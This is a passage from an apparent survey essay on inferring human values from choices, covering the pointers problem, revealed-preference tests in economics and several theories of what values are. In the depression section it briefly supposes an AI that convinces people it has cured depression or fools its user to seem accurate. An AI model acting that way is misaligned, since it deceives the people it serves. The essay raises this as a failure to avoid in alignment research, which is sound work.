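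*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a version of this formula for a sequence of actions, in which the person's beliefs change with each observation and her choices follow a Boltzmann model. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) compares possible goals one step at a time, combining how well each goal explained the earlier steps with how well it explains the latest one. Both methods need a model of the person's mind. *AutoToM* (2025) builds this model automatically by proposing one for each situation and then adjusting which mental variables it contains.

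Some of this research now includes latent variables less tangible than the location of a noodle shop. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses one kind of model to infer people's desires and their beliefs about their physical surroundings and about social relationships. Nobody observes a friendship directly, so this is closer to what Wentworth has in mind. The paper compares the model with human observers' judgements, as Evans and colleagues did.

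These methods can help with the audit, but they don't solve the pointers problem. They usually describe a belief as a probability distribution over states of the world, and those states come from the observer's model. The methods can therefore represent a donor who is wrong about which wells work, but not one whose idea of clean water has no counterpart in that model.

### People she never thinks about

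The donor may care about everybody's happiness, including that of people she has never heard of. Wentworth explains how this is possible for someone with a limited mind. Suppose her utility is a sum over people, $\sum_i f(X_i)$, and she is choosing between two actions that affect only person 3. All the other terms are the same for both actions, so she only has to compare the values of $f(X_3)$. Programmers call this lazy evaluation, which means computing a quantity only when something else needs it.

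Her choices therefore reveal nothing about the terms they don't affect. She would act the same way whether she valued a stranger in Mumbai as much as a villager or not at all. The difference is irrelevant to her own decisions but matters for a machine whose actions affect Mumbai.

The machine can't always rely on her to correct it afterwards either. In a later review of his essay, Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. We would care whether the names were on it, but if someone left them off, we might never know. An observer can only guess at such values from those her choices reveal.

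### When a concept falls apart

Sometimes a person has thought carefully about what they value, but science later describes it differently. AI alignment researcher Abram Demski gives the example of depression in his essay *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition behind a person's symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. With five symptoms, a model needs ten links to connect every pair, but only five to connect each symptom to one hidden cause. The hidden cause is therefore convenient to believe in, even if it doesn't exist.

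A machine with a detailed model of the symptoms may have no variable for depression. Demski warns that the machine shouldn't respond by trying to convince people it has cured depression, or by going back to people's cruder model, because it would then be less help to them.

Wentworth looks for the best translation between the two models. Demski thinks there may not be a good one, and that the person's own beliefs should determine which models the machine uses. We can believe that an expert psychiatrist judges depression better than we do, even if we can't follow their theory. Demski wants people to be able to trust a machine this way. The machine's estimates should be correlated with the truth as the person's own model describes it. If the estimates only had to agree with the person's, the machine could succeed by fooling the person.

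The donor's idea of clean water could be ambiguous in the same way. She might mean that the water is clear, that it contains no germs, or that people can drink it for twenty years without harm. If she has never heard of arsenic in groundwater, she has probably never made a choice that shows which she means. Under Demski's proposal, a machine could use a toxicologist's model, because she would trust a toxicologist's judgement over her own. This seems right, but it works only because she trusts the right person. If she had more faith in a charity director who dismissed the danger, the same rule would lead to poisoned wells. The rule could instead rely on whomever she would trust after careful reflection, but her donations are even weaker evidence of that.

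### When the model is simply wrong

Wentworth uses ghosts as an example of a concept that matches nothing. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are none, a machine can seemingly ignore the wish. Demski's harder case is a person who justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, this person might keep these values without the explanation, drop them and keep only simple pleasures such as beauty and dancing, or try to keep whatever they would have valued without the belief. The person wouldn't trust their own first reaction, so a machine needs to do more than predict that reaction and act on it.

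One commenter replied that most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts and would still guide them. Another thought that even a small case is ambiguous. Someone who lights incense for the ghosts may also do it because everyone else does or because they like incense, and those two motives would remain without the ghosts.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Wentworth's essay, suggests that the difficulty comes partly from treating a person's model of the world as fixed. She compares the problem to an "ontological crisis", De Blanc's name for what happens when an agent changes its ontology, the set of things it takes to exist. Because people learn, she proposes treating their model as a starting point that many theories can fill in with more detail.

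In her formal version, the person has a fixed set of coarse states, $S_{\text{ont}}$, and a reward $r$ for each. Every detailed theory has its own states $S$ and a map $\iota$ that assigns each detailed state to a coarse one. The reward of a detailed state $s$ is then $r(\iota(s))$. For the donor, the coarse states might be "the village has clean water" and "the village doesn't have clean water". The map for a chemist's theory would assign every possible mixture of substances to one of the two. The donor could then learn any amount of chemistry and still want the same thing.

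But the map still needs a source, and deciding which coarse state to assign to water with a little arsenic in it is the same question as before. The coarse states are also fixed, so if they include happy ghosts and unhappy ghosts but not the absence of ghosts, a theory without ghosts has no suitable state to map to.

Kosoy agrees with Demski that the machine should adopt the person's starting beliefs as well as their utility function, so that the person would consider it rational to run the machine. But to infer someone's beliefs and utilities, an observer has to assume that they act nearly optimally given those beliefs, so a machine with the same beliefs seems unable to do better. Kosoy answers that the machine can observe and do things that the person can't. She counts access to a computer among these advantages because it lets the machine consider more theories.

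### How a desire gets attached to a concept

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a hypothesis about how people come to want things they never observe. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes a learning process that compares how much a person desires something with the reward signal in their brain, and adjusts the desire if the two don't match. The reward signal is a physical event, but the desire attaches to a concept in the person's model of the world, often whichever one they were thinking about when the reward came. So the donor can come to want wells she has only read about.

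If Byrnes is right, the donor's brain has already faced the same problem as someone inferring her values from her donations, because wells, reports and her own generosity all predicted her good feelings equally well. In his account, the brain tends to keep crediting the first concept that predicts a reward well, because no prediction error remains to correct. Two donors could therefore make identical donations but want different things, if one was thinking about the villagers when the first report arrived and the other was admiring the photographs. Each would want something definite, but finding out what would require looking at how they think.

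Byrnes also expects the process to leave people with somewhat inconsistent desires. The same plan can appeal to a person when they think about it one way but not another. A single utility function of latent variables would then only approximate their desires, even with the right variables.

### A utility function over a machine's latent states

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, would take the inputs to a person's utility function from the machine's own model of the world. The machine would have a separate world model, trained only to predict its observations, that summarises the world at each moment in a latent state. One program would find the person, called the operator, inside this model and estimate the operator's policy. Another would infer a utility function that takes a sequence of latent states and returns a number. The evidence would include the model's predictions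 of what the operator would do in situations that never happened, based on everything it has learned about people.

The proposal ranks utility functions by how simple they are and how good they make the operator look. If $K(U)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of a utility function $U$, the probability of $U$ is proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well as the operator, according to } U)}.$$

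If only one random policy in a thousand does as well as the operator, $U$ gets a bonus worth about 10 bits of simplicity. This helps against two of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations. A reward of zero everywhere gets no bonus, because all policies do equally well under it, and neither does a reward under which the operator always picks the worst action. The method relies on the normative assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

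For the donor, the world model could include both the wells and the reports. If the model correctly predicts that she would stop giving to a charity that faked its reports, a utility function over wells will explain her policy better than one over reports.

The researchers have tried the method only on a very small example, and they list several obstacles. Nobody knows how to find a person inside a neural network's world model, even in principle. The search might also pick out something that pursues a simpler goal more effectively than a person does, such as a chess program. They don't know how long the sequences of states should be, because short ones leave out some of what people value and very long ones are impractical. People may not resemble utility maximisers closely enough for the method to work, though the researchers think they probably do.

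The ontology problem also arises here, because the machine's latent states may be very different from human concepts. Suppose the number of reports is a single variable in the machine's model, while "the village has clean water" takes 30 more bits to define. The preference for simplicity then favours reports by about a billion to one. This would be offset only if random policies that do as well as the donor were a billion times rarer when we count wells than when we count reports. The handicap would disappear if the model already had a variable for clean water. But the machine forms its variables to predict its own observations, which may, like the donor's, consist mostly of reports.

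## Whether revealed-preference methods in economics avoid the problem

Working out what the donor wants requires assumptions about how she thinks. Economists have tried since the 1930s to infer preferences with as few such assumptions as possible. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer demand on what people buy at given prices, without relying on utility, which nobody can observe. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she buys. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, she must then never buy the other basket when she could afford the first.

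Machine-learning researchers adopted economists' idea of inferring preferences from choices. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, many papers on recommender systems assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding. But economists also developed a test that can show that no utility function fits a person's choices, and standard IRL has no such test.

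### When purchases fit a utility function

Suppose bread costs $1 a loaf and milk $2 a bottle, and a shopper buys one loaf and two bottles for $5. Two loaves and one bottle would have cost only $4, and the remaining dollar would have bought a third loaf. If more is always better for her, she must prefer one loaf and two bottles to two loaves and one bottle. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two loaves and one bottle for $5, when one loaf and two bottles would have cost $4. By the same reasoning, she now prefers two loaves and one bottle, so no utility function that rises with the quantities can explain both purchases.

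Longer purchase records can contain longer circles of preference. A purchased basket is revealed preferred to every basket that cost no more at the time, and strictly preferred to every basket that cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain of these preferences that returns to its starting point and contains at least one strict preference. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function under which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford.

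Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a proof that also constructs the function. For each purchase $t$, with prices $p^t$ and basket $x^t$, we look for a utility $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$, roughly the value of an extra dollar, such that for every pair of purchases

$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t\cdot(x^s - x^t).$$

For the shopper above, these inequalities require each basket's utility to be lower than the other's, so they have no solution. Another shopper faces the same prices but buys two loaves and one bottle in the first week, and one loaf and two bottles in the second. She spends $4 each time, and the basket she buys in the other week would have cost $5. Setting both utilities to 0 and both $\lambda$s to 1 satisfies the inequalities. The utility of $a$ loaves and $b$ bottles is then the lowest value that any purchase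 allows it:

$$U(a,b) = \min(a+2b,\; 2a+b) - 4.$$

Both of her baskets have a utility of 0, and nothing else she could afford has more.

The product $a \times b$ also explains both purchases, but it ranks some baskets she hasn't bought differently. $U$ ranks eight loaves and one bottle above three of each, while the product ranks them the other way. So her utility function is only partially identifiable, like a reward function in IRL.

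The test can detect inconsistent choices only because of two assumptions. The first is that more is better. Without it, a utility function that gives every basket the same number would fit any record, just as a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The second is that a basket's utility doesn't depend on prices. An IRL algorithm that treats each week as a separate state with its own rewards can give the same basket a high reward one week and a low one the next, and will fit the inconsistent shopper perfectly. An IRL researcher could impose this restriction too, but the standard method lets the reward depend on the state.

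Passing the test doesn't show that someone's values are a utility function. Suppose a man cares first about bread, and considers milk only when two baskets contain the same amount of bread. If quantities can vary continuously, no utility function represents this strict priority. He spends all his money on bread. Someone who valued a loaf a thousand times as much as a bottle of milk would do the same, unless a loaf cost more than a thousand times as much as a bottle. Any finite record of purchases has a highest price ratio, so a utility function that gives bread a large enough weight will always fit the man's purchases.

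Dziewulski and colleagues list similar tests that economists have devised for narrower hypotheses, including expected utility and exponential discounting. An economist could use the test for exponential discounting to check whether the runner's choices fit that model before assuming that they do.

### How consistent people are

A shopper's choices can satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) only because her budgets gave her no way to violate it. If her income doubles while prices stay the same, and she always spends her whole income, she can't violate GARP whatever she buys. A good experiment therefore needs many budgets that cross one another.

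*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts. The computer drew a new budget line each round, so adding a point to one account might mean giving up two points in the other. It then picked one of the accounts at random, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, each participant received the earnings from one randomly chosen round, at €0.25 a point.

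Only 269 of the participants, or 22.8%, never violated GARP. Choi and colleagues measured the size of violations with Afriat's efficiency index. They relaxed GARP by treating a chosen basket as revealed preferred only to alternatives that cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the person spent, rather than to everything that cost no more. The index is the highest $e$ at which the circles disappear. The inconsistent shopper spent $5 each time and turned down a basket that cost $4, so her index is 0.8.

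The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659, and all 25,000 of them violated GARP. The economist Hal Varian had suggested 0.95 as the threshold for close enough to utility maximisation, and 45.2% of the Dutch participants scored above it. However, no theory determines where the threshold should be.

So a utility function describes many people's choices between two accounts fairly well, and much better than chance. But this is a favourable case, because the options differ only in amounts of money and we can assume everybody wants more. People may be less consistent when they are unsure. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow.

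Choi and colleagues treat inconsistency as a sign of poor decisions. Younger, richer and better-educated participants were more consistent, and so were men. Households had 15–19% more wealth when the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher on the consistency index, and the link changed little when the researchers controlled for past income and other possible explanations. This suggests that some of the inconsistency reflects mistakes. But the evidence comes from outside the choices themselves, and treating lower wealth as a sign of mistakes assumes that people want to be wealthy.

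Consistent choices can also be poor ones. Someone who buys all their points in the same account, even when they cost twice as much there, gets a perfect score for consistency. Both accounts were equally likely to pay out, so the same money spent in the other account would have bought the same chance of winning twice as many points. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each participant's record, with the accounts swapped, and recalculated the index. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This stricter test relies on a further assumption about what is better, namely that the size of a prize matters but the colour of the account it comes from does not.

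The index can give a perfect score to choices that violate GARP. Suppose a shopper buys four units of each of two goods for $12, when two of the first and five of the second would have cost $9. Later she buys two of the first and five of the second for $12, when four of each would also have cost $12. This violates GARP, but lowering $e$ even slightly below 1 removes the violation, so her index is 1. If she had bought 3.99 of the first and 4.02 of the second the first time, she would have spent the same amount and there would have been no violation. Lanier and Quah (2024) use a similar example in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* to prove that no index can both change continuously with the data and give a perfect score only to records that a continuous, increasing utility function fits.

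They also show that, for most of the usual measures, an inconsistent record generally has no best-fitting utility function of this kind, because whichever function we pick, another fits slightly better. They therefore propose looking for comparisons that come out the same under every function that fits well enough. One basket is robustly preferred to another if there is some utility function such that every function that fits at least as well ranks the first basket at least as high as the second. This method may leave some baskets unranked, as the sets of utilities for the undecided student did. For the consistent shopper, it can't rank eight loaves and one bottle against three of each, because functions that fit her record perfectly rank them differently.

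### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen questioned the assumption that an option is the same thing on every menu. In his example, a dinner guest declines the last apple in a basket because taking it would be rude, but she would have taken one if there had been two. Her choices violate the weak axiom because adding a second apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, yet she has made no mistake.

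An IRL algorithm that records only whether she takes an apple misses that her choice depends on whether it is the last one. As with the drinker who wanted variety, the record leaves out the context of the choice. If 80% of the baskets held several apples, the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ estimates that taking an apple has $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, more utility for her than taking nothing. A machine relying on that estimate would take the last apple for her.

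Menus can also carry information. In a 1957 example from the mathematicians Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders fish when the waiter offers steak or fish. The waiter then remembers that the kitchen also has frog's legs and snails, and the diner switches to steak. He believes that only good restaurants serve frog's legs, and he wants steak only from a good restaurant. Unlike the guest, who declines the apple because of what else is in the basket, the diner cares about the quality of the steak, which the longer menu helps him judge.

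Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that the idea of judging consistency from choices alone is "essentially confused". Unlike two statements, two choices, such as taking an apple on one occasion and declining it on another, can conflict only given some view of what the person is trying to do. His chapter *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* defends the same position.

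As with circular preferences, describing the options more finely removes the inconsistency, here by treating "the last apple" and "one of several apples" as different options. In the extreme case, the description of every option includes the whole menu. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) point out in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* that choices then logically cannot violate the consistency conditions. No option appears on more than one menu, so nothing learned from one menu applies to another.

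Bhattacharyya and colleagues prefer to treat taking an apple from two different menus as different options only if the menus differ in some feature that matters to the person. We can predict that the guest will also leave a single pear if that feature is "last of its kind", but not if it is "last apple". The economists Bossert and Suzumura instead keep the options as they are and treat whatever good manners forbid as unavailable. This assumes that the guest always follows good manners, but a guest who loves mangoes and hasn't had one for five years might take the last one anyway.

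Each repair works if we know why the guest declined the apple. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that Sen's argument therefore still holds, since choosing the right description requires knowing the person's motives. A machine could guess at several motives and compare how well each predicts the guest's choices from new baskets. That would be useful evidence, but the machine would still need some idea of which features of a basket could matter to a guest.

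### Leaving conflicting choices unranked

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a way to judge what is better for a person without looking for a utility function. It ranks $x$ above $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available.

Suppose a man buys a snack every morning and night from a kiosk that sells fruit, cake and crackers. He prefers fruit to cake in the morning and cake to fruit at night, and he never buys crackers if he can have either. Bernheim and Rangel's method ranks both fruit and cake above crackers but doesn't rank them against each other. The result is a partial ranking, not a utility function. A machine that uses it can rule out crackers but has no basis for choosing between fruit and cake.

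His ranking has a gap even though, unlike the student with two job offers, he knows what he wants each time. The gap arises because the analyst treats the time of day as what Bernheim and Rangel call an ancillary condition, something that affects a choice without being part of what the person gets. If cake at night is a different treat from cake in the morning, his choices don't conflict, and the machine should serve fruit in the morning and cake at night. If he is ordering a snack for noon the next day, the time when he orders seems less relevant. His purchases don't show whether the time of day is an ancillary condition or part of what he gets.

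The ranking can never contain a cycle if the person has chosen at least once from every menu. Suppose a woman picks an apple over a biscuit, a biscuit over cake, and cake over an apple. If the method ranked all three pairs this way, she could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because each option would have a higher-ranked one beside it. But she has chosen from that menu. If she took the apple, then she has chosen the apple when cake was available and cake when the apple was available, so the method leaves those two unranked. It still ranks the apple above the biscuit and the biscuit above the cake.

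If she had taken the biscuit from the full menu, the method would have ranked the biscuit above the cake and the cake above the apple. Her choice from this one menu determines where the method breaks the circle. As with the circular gambles, it is not obvious that a single choice should have so much influence on the ranking.

The method is also very sensitive to slips. One absent-minded purchase of crackers removes the ranking of fruit above crackers. Someone who picks the wrong snack 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 choices. The Boltzmann model has the opposite weakness, since it treats any inconsistency as noise.

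Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to discard some choices. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that the visitors want to be run over. If the kiosk's lights are broken at night and the man can't see the fruit, perhaps his night-time choices should be discarded too, and the method then ranks fruit above cake. If he is merely tired, it is much less clear that they should be. Choosing which choices to count requires a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour can't supply, though Bernheim and Rangel hope to base it on evidence about how people perceive, remember and pay attention.

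### Options a person overlooks

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) keeps the assumption that a person has a complete ranking of the options but drops the assumption that she considers all of them. She picks the best of the options she notices. The key condition is that removing an option she overlooked doesn't change which others she notices.

It follows that if removing an option changes her choice, she must have noticed it, and since she chose something else, she prefers what she chose to that option. The woman takes the apple from the full menu but takes the cake once the biscuit is gone, so she noticed the biscuit and prefers the apple to it.

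Nothing else follows from her four choices. She might like cake best but overlook it whenever there is a biscuit. She would then choose the biscuit when offered only those two, and the apple when offered all three, as she does. In that case, Bernheim and Rangel's method would wrongly rank the biscuit above the cake. A machine using that method would remove the cake whenever a biscuit was available, while a machine that allowed for inattention would point the cake out to her.

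Someone's choices can also contradict this model. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that choices fit it if and only if the preferences inferred this way contain no cycle. But the condition on attention isn't always plausible. A diner might read short menus carefully and order her usual dish from any menu with more than five items. If the restaurant removes a dish she had overlooked from a six-item menu, she will start to notice the others.

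The woman's four choices therefore support different conclusions under different assumptions. For the Boltzmann model, the table assumes that $\beta = 1$ and that she faces each menu equally often.

| Method | What it infers from the four choices | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model | The apple's utility is 0.94 higher than that of the biscuit and the cake, which tie | Inconsistency is random error |
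| Consistency test | No ranking fits | She makes no errors, considers everything on offer and sees each option as the same thing on every menu |
| Bernheim and Rangel's ranking | Apple above biscuit, biscuit above cake, apple and cake unranked | All four choices count |
| Revealed attention | Apple above biscuit | Removing an overlooked option doesn't change what she notices |
| Including the menu in every option | Nothing that applies to another menu | An option may be a different thing to her on every menu |

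### The rational agent inside

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the project of removing mistakes from people's choices to find the preferences underneath. They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its actions. Psychology gives little reason to believe that such an agent exists.

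"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" discusses a cafeteria where customers are more likely to take whatever is displayed most prominently. We might define a customer's true preference as the one he would have if he reasoned perfectly. But even with complete information, unlimited attention and full self-control, he might still find cake more tempting when it is at the front, because logic doesn't require his feelings about cake to be the same wherever it is displayed. Perfect reasoning doesn't guarantee a single ranking of cake and fruit, so there may be no hidden preference for the economist to uncover.

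The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct for particular errors without supposing that anyone contains an inner rational agent. Bernheim defends his method similarly in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). He accepts that people may construct their judgements when they have to choose. He counts a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and would have chosen differently had they understood them. This definition doesn't require a hidden preference.

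These replies seem right about the visitor who looks the wrong way, because we can say what he misunderstood and he would agree. They help less with the cafeteria, where the customer knows what he is choosing and still wants different things depending on the display. Bernheim and Rangel's method would leave cake and fruit unranked for him, which avoids inventing a preference but gives the cafeteria no basis for deciding what to put at the front.

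Sugden proposes that economists give people more opportunities to get whatever they may turn out to want, instead of trying to satisfy their preferences. This approach doesn't require consistent preferences, so it suits the cafeteria customer. It is less useful to someone who wants an assistant to order lunch for him, because the assistant has to choose a meal.

### Whether preference is more than choice

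All these methods use choices as evidence, but economists and philosophers disagree about what the choices are evidence of. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman argues that a preference is a person's judgement of how options compare in every respect the person considers relevant, and that choices result from preferences together with beliefs. For example, Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. If preference were simply choice, his suicide would show that he preferred death to life with her, although he wanted life with her most.

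Hausman also allows for preferences that no choice could reveal, such as the donor's concern for strangers whom her donations don't affect. On his view, an algorithm can fit a person's choices perfectly and still miss most of what that person prefers.

In *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021) accepts that Romeo's beliefs matter, but argues that the example shows only that we have to describe the options as the person sees them. Romeo thought he was choosing between death and a life without Juliet. If the options are described that way, his preference can still be a pattern in what he chooses, and economists need not say anything about evaluations in his mind. She calls this concession a limited mentalism because it refers to the person's mind only to determine what the options are.

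Thoma's position suits an economist who wants to predict demand and doesn't need to know what shoppers are thinking. It is harder to rely on when a machine has to act for someone, because a pattern of choices may show only what was available. Li mentions Sen's observation that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. Someone who has never been able to afford a doctor may stop wanting to see one. Her choices may be consistent, but a machine that matched them would not pay for a doctor even after she became rich. Hausman's account doesn't solve this either, since she may sincerely judge that doctors aren't worth the money. Neither view of preference settles whether her present judgement should count, which is a question about her welfare.

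On both accounts, a record of what Romeo did is not enough to infer what he preferred. Hausman also needs to know what Romeo believed, and Thoma what he took his options to be. The economists' methods avoid part of IRL's difficulty because they can detect that no utility function fits and return a partial ranking instead. But someone must first decide whether the last apple counts as the same option as any other apple, and whether the man's choices at night count as much as his choices in the morning.

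## Proposals for what kind of thing human values are

Unlike Hausman and Thoma, who state what they take a preference to be, researchers who try to align AI with human values rarely explain what they mean by values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that 79% neither define nor describe values.

One survey covers 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 that treat values as a central concern. They were drawn from 576 papers citing an initial set of four, each of which had more than 1,000 citations. Two annotators read each of the 94 papers and answered 13 questions about it. By their count, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% rely on maximising a utility function, and 91% don't say whose values they mean.

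These figures are rough. Three of the four starting papers are about training models on human feedback, so the papers that cite them probably rely on preferences more than the field as a whole does. The annotators also disagreed a lot. On whether a paper defines values, they gave the same answer 75% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. (The paper's text puts average agreement at about 85%, but the figures in its table average 70%.) Still, the 79% figure would have to be very wrong for most of these papers to define values.

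Using preferences as a stand-in for values already takes a position on what values are, and several researchers have defended other positions. One example shows how they differ. A man has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday when someone offers him a ticket to a concert that day, which he has wanted to hear for years. He turns it down and carries boxes all day. Months later he faces the same choice with another friend, but now his AI assistant could hire movers, who would do the job better than him.

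An IRL algorithm that recorded what he did the first time will infer that he likes helping people move and will send him again. One that recorded only whether the friend's furniture arrived will hire the movers.

### Building a utility function out of conflicting preferences

Armstrong wants to construct a utility function for a person who may not have one, starting from what he calls partial preferences. As *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains, a partial preference is a simple comparison, such as "A is better than B", together with the mental model the person was using when they made it. Anything that shows people making such comparisons counts as evidence, including what they say.

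The procedure sorts these comparisons by level, with preferences about the world at the bottom and preferences about other preferences above them. It combines them from the top down, and the result at each level can change how it combines the next. The output is a utility function over whole histories of the world.

Armstrong considers people's values contradictory, underdefined and easy to manipulate, so he wants this function only to be adequate and doesn't claim that it already existed in the person's head. This makes his proposal hard to refute by pointing to circular or shifting preferences, because he designed the procedure for conflicting inputs.

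The weakness of this approach is that the result depends on the procedure. Suppose the man prefers the concert to carrying boxes with a strength of 5, and prefers keeping his word to breaking it with a strength of 4. He also thinks his own pleasure should count half as much once he has given his word. If the assistant applies this higher-level preference first, keeping his word wins by 4 to 2.5. If it compares only the two ordinary preferences, the concert wins by 5 to 4. Applying the higher-level preference first favours his opinion of how he should choose over what he enjoys. Someone who thinks he is too hard on himself would start with the ordinary preferences instead. His preferences can't determine which order is right, so the order is a normative assumption.

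The comparisons don't include movers either. He made them while picturing a choice between going and not going, so somebody has to decide whether sending movers counts as keeping his word, which is the pointers problem again.

### Looking inside the decision

Worley (2020), in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, reverses the standard view that a person's preferences produce their decisions. He thinks preferences are regularities that an observer finds in someone's actions afterwards, although people also notice their own preferences and take them into account next time. He defines values as the inputs to the process that generates decisions, and the output of that process is an action. His best guess is that these inputs consist of valence, roughly how good or bad something feels, and that valence comes from the brain's attempts to minimise its prediction errors.

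The evidence would have to come largely from neuroscience. Perhaps the man decided as he did because the thought of cancelling on his friend felt worse than the thought of missing the concert. But *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* contains no rule for turning such a feeling into advice, so the assistant can't yet use the agenda to decide whether to hire the movers.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the agenda, found it plausible that the brain rates most decisions and predictions in a single currency. But he denied that this currency is what we mean by values, since words such as "taste", "intention" and "preference" describe people at a higher level than that of brain processes. Similarly, a chess program's plan to attack the king isn't any of the voltages in the chip that produce its moves. Worley replied that he may have claimed too much, and that the question about the brain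 is necessary but not the only one.

Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) also starts from the brain but stays closer to the ordinary meaning of "values". He objects to defining values as preferences, partly because preferences leave out what goes on inside the person. In one psychological test, a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats even though they understand the rule. Their choices seem to show that they prefer fewer treats, which is surely wrong.

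Sotala suggests that the brain forms concepts that group situations with similar expected future reward, and attaches a good or bad feeling to each concept. In this account, a person's values are the concepts that carry such feelings. The feeling depends on both the concept and the context, such as being hungry or afraid.

He cites evidence that feelings track expected reward in this way. Rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes, but when deprived of salt they start to want them, even before they have tried one in that state. A fear of snakes can spread to zoos and then to any invitation that might lead to a zoo, much as a learning algorithm passes expected reward back from one state to the states before it.

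To learn someone's values, a machine would first find out what that person finds rewarding, then map their concepts and the feelings attached to them. In an unfamiliar case, it would predict how rewarding the person would find the result. So the assistant would try to predict how the man would feel at the concert while strangers packed his friend's kitchen, and hire the movers if it expected him to feel fine. It couldn't remove his guilt instead, because Sotala would also have the machine judge its own actions by the person's values, and most people wouldn't approve of a machine that altered their minds.

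However, a person can keep a promise without feeling much about it. Sotala acknowledges that his framework would not have predicted a related finding, that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas. He also has to choose between the brain's wanting and liking systems. He builds mainly on liking because his intuition is that wants without liking are more like compulsions. That choice seems reasonable for an addict, but it is another normative assumption, and he calls it a preliminary conjecture.

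*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's theory that values are influences on decisions, each activated by particular contexts. When a friend's smile feels rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with that friend. The man's promise might weigh heavily while he is talking to his friend and hardly at all while he is looking at a seating plan. An assistant that relied on this theory would get different answers depending on when it asked him, and the theory doesn't determine which moment should count.

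### Values that follow from other values

No one's behaviour shows everything they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, despite never having met the cousin or heard of him dealing with scorpions. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health.

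De Font-Reaulx represents a value as an outcome paired with a number, and calculates the number as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

Here $r(o)$ is what the outcome $o$ is worth for its own sake. The impact is how much $o$ changes the expected value of a further outcome $x_i$, according to the person's beliefs. If a woman thinks a vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 20% to 10%, and avoiding flu is worth 50 to her, then being vaccinated is worth 5 even if she gets nothing else from it. An IRL algorithm given data on her choice may assign the reward to being vaccinated in itself. It then has no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu.

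The evidence therefore includes a person's beliefs and other values as well as their actions. This helps most with events that have never happened, where nobody's past choices are a guide. We can predict that people would hate an unprecedented catastrophe because it would destroy so much else they care about.

It matters a great deal which values are basic. Suppose the man wants to help only so that his friend's move succeeds, which is worth 10 to him. He thinks the move has a 90% chance of succeeding with his help and a 50% chance without it, so his help has an impact of 4. Carrying boxes is unpleasant and worth −1, so helping is worth 3. The concert is worth 2, so he helps. Now suppose he doesn't mind how the move goes, but keeping his word is worth 4 for its own sake. With the same −1 for carrying boxes, helping is again worth 3, and he makes the same choice.

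If the movers give the move a 95% chance of success whether or not he comes, the two explanations lead to different choices. If he cared about the move, helping is now worth −1, so he should go to the concert. If he cared about keeping his word, and sending movers would break it, helping is still worth 3, so he should go himself.

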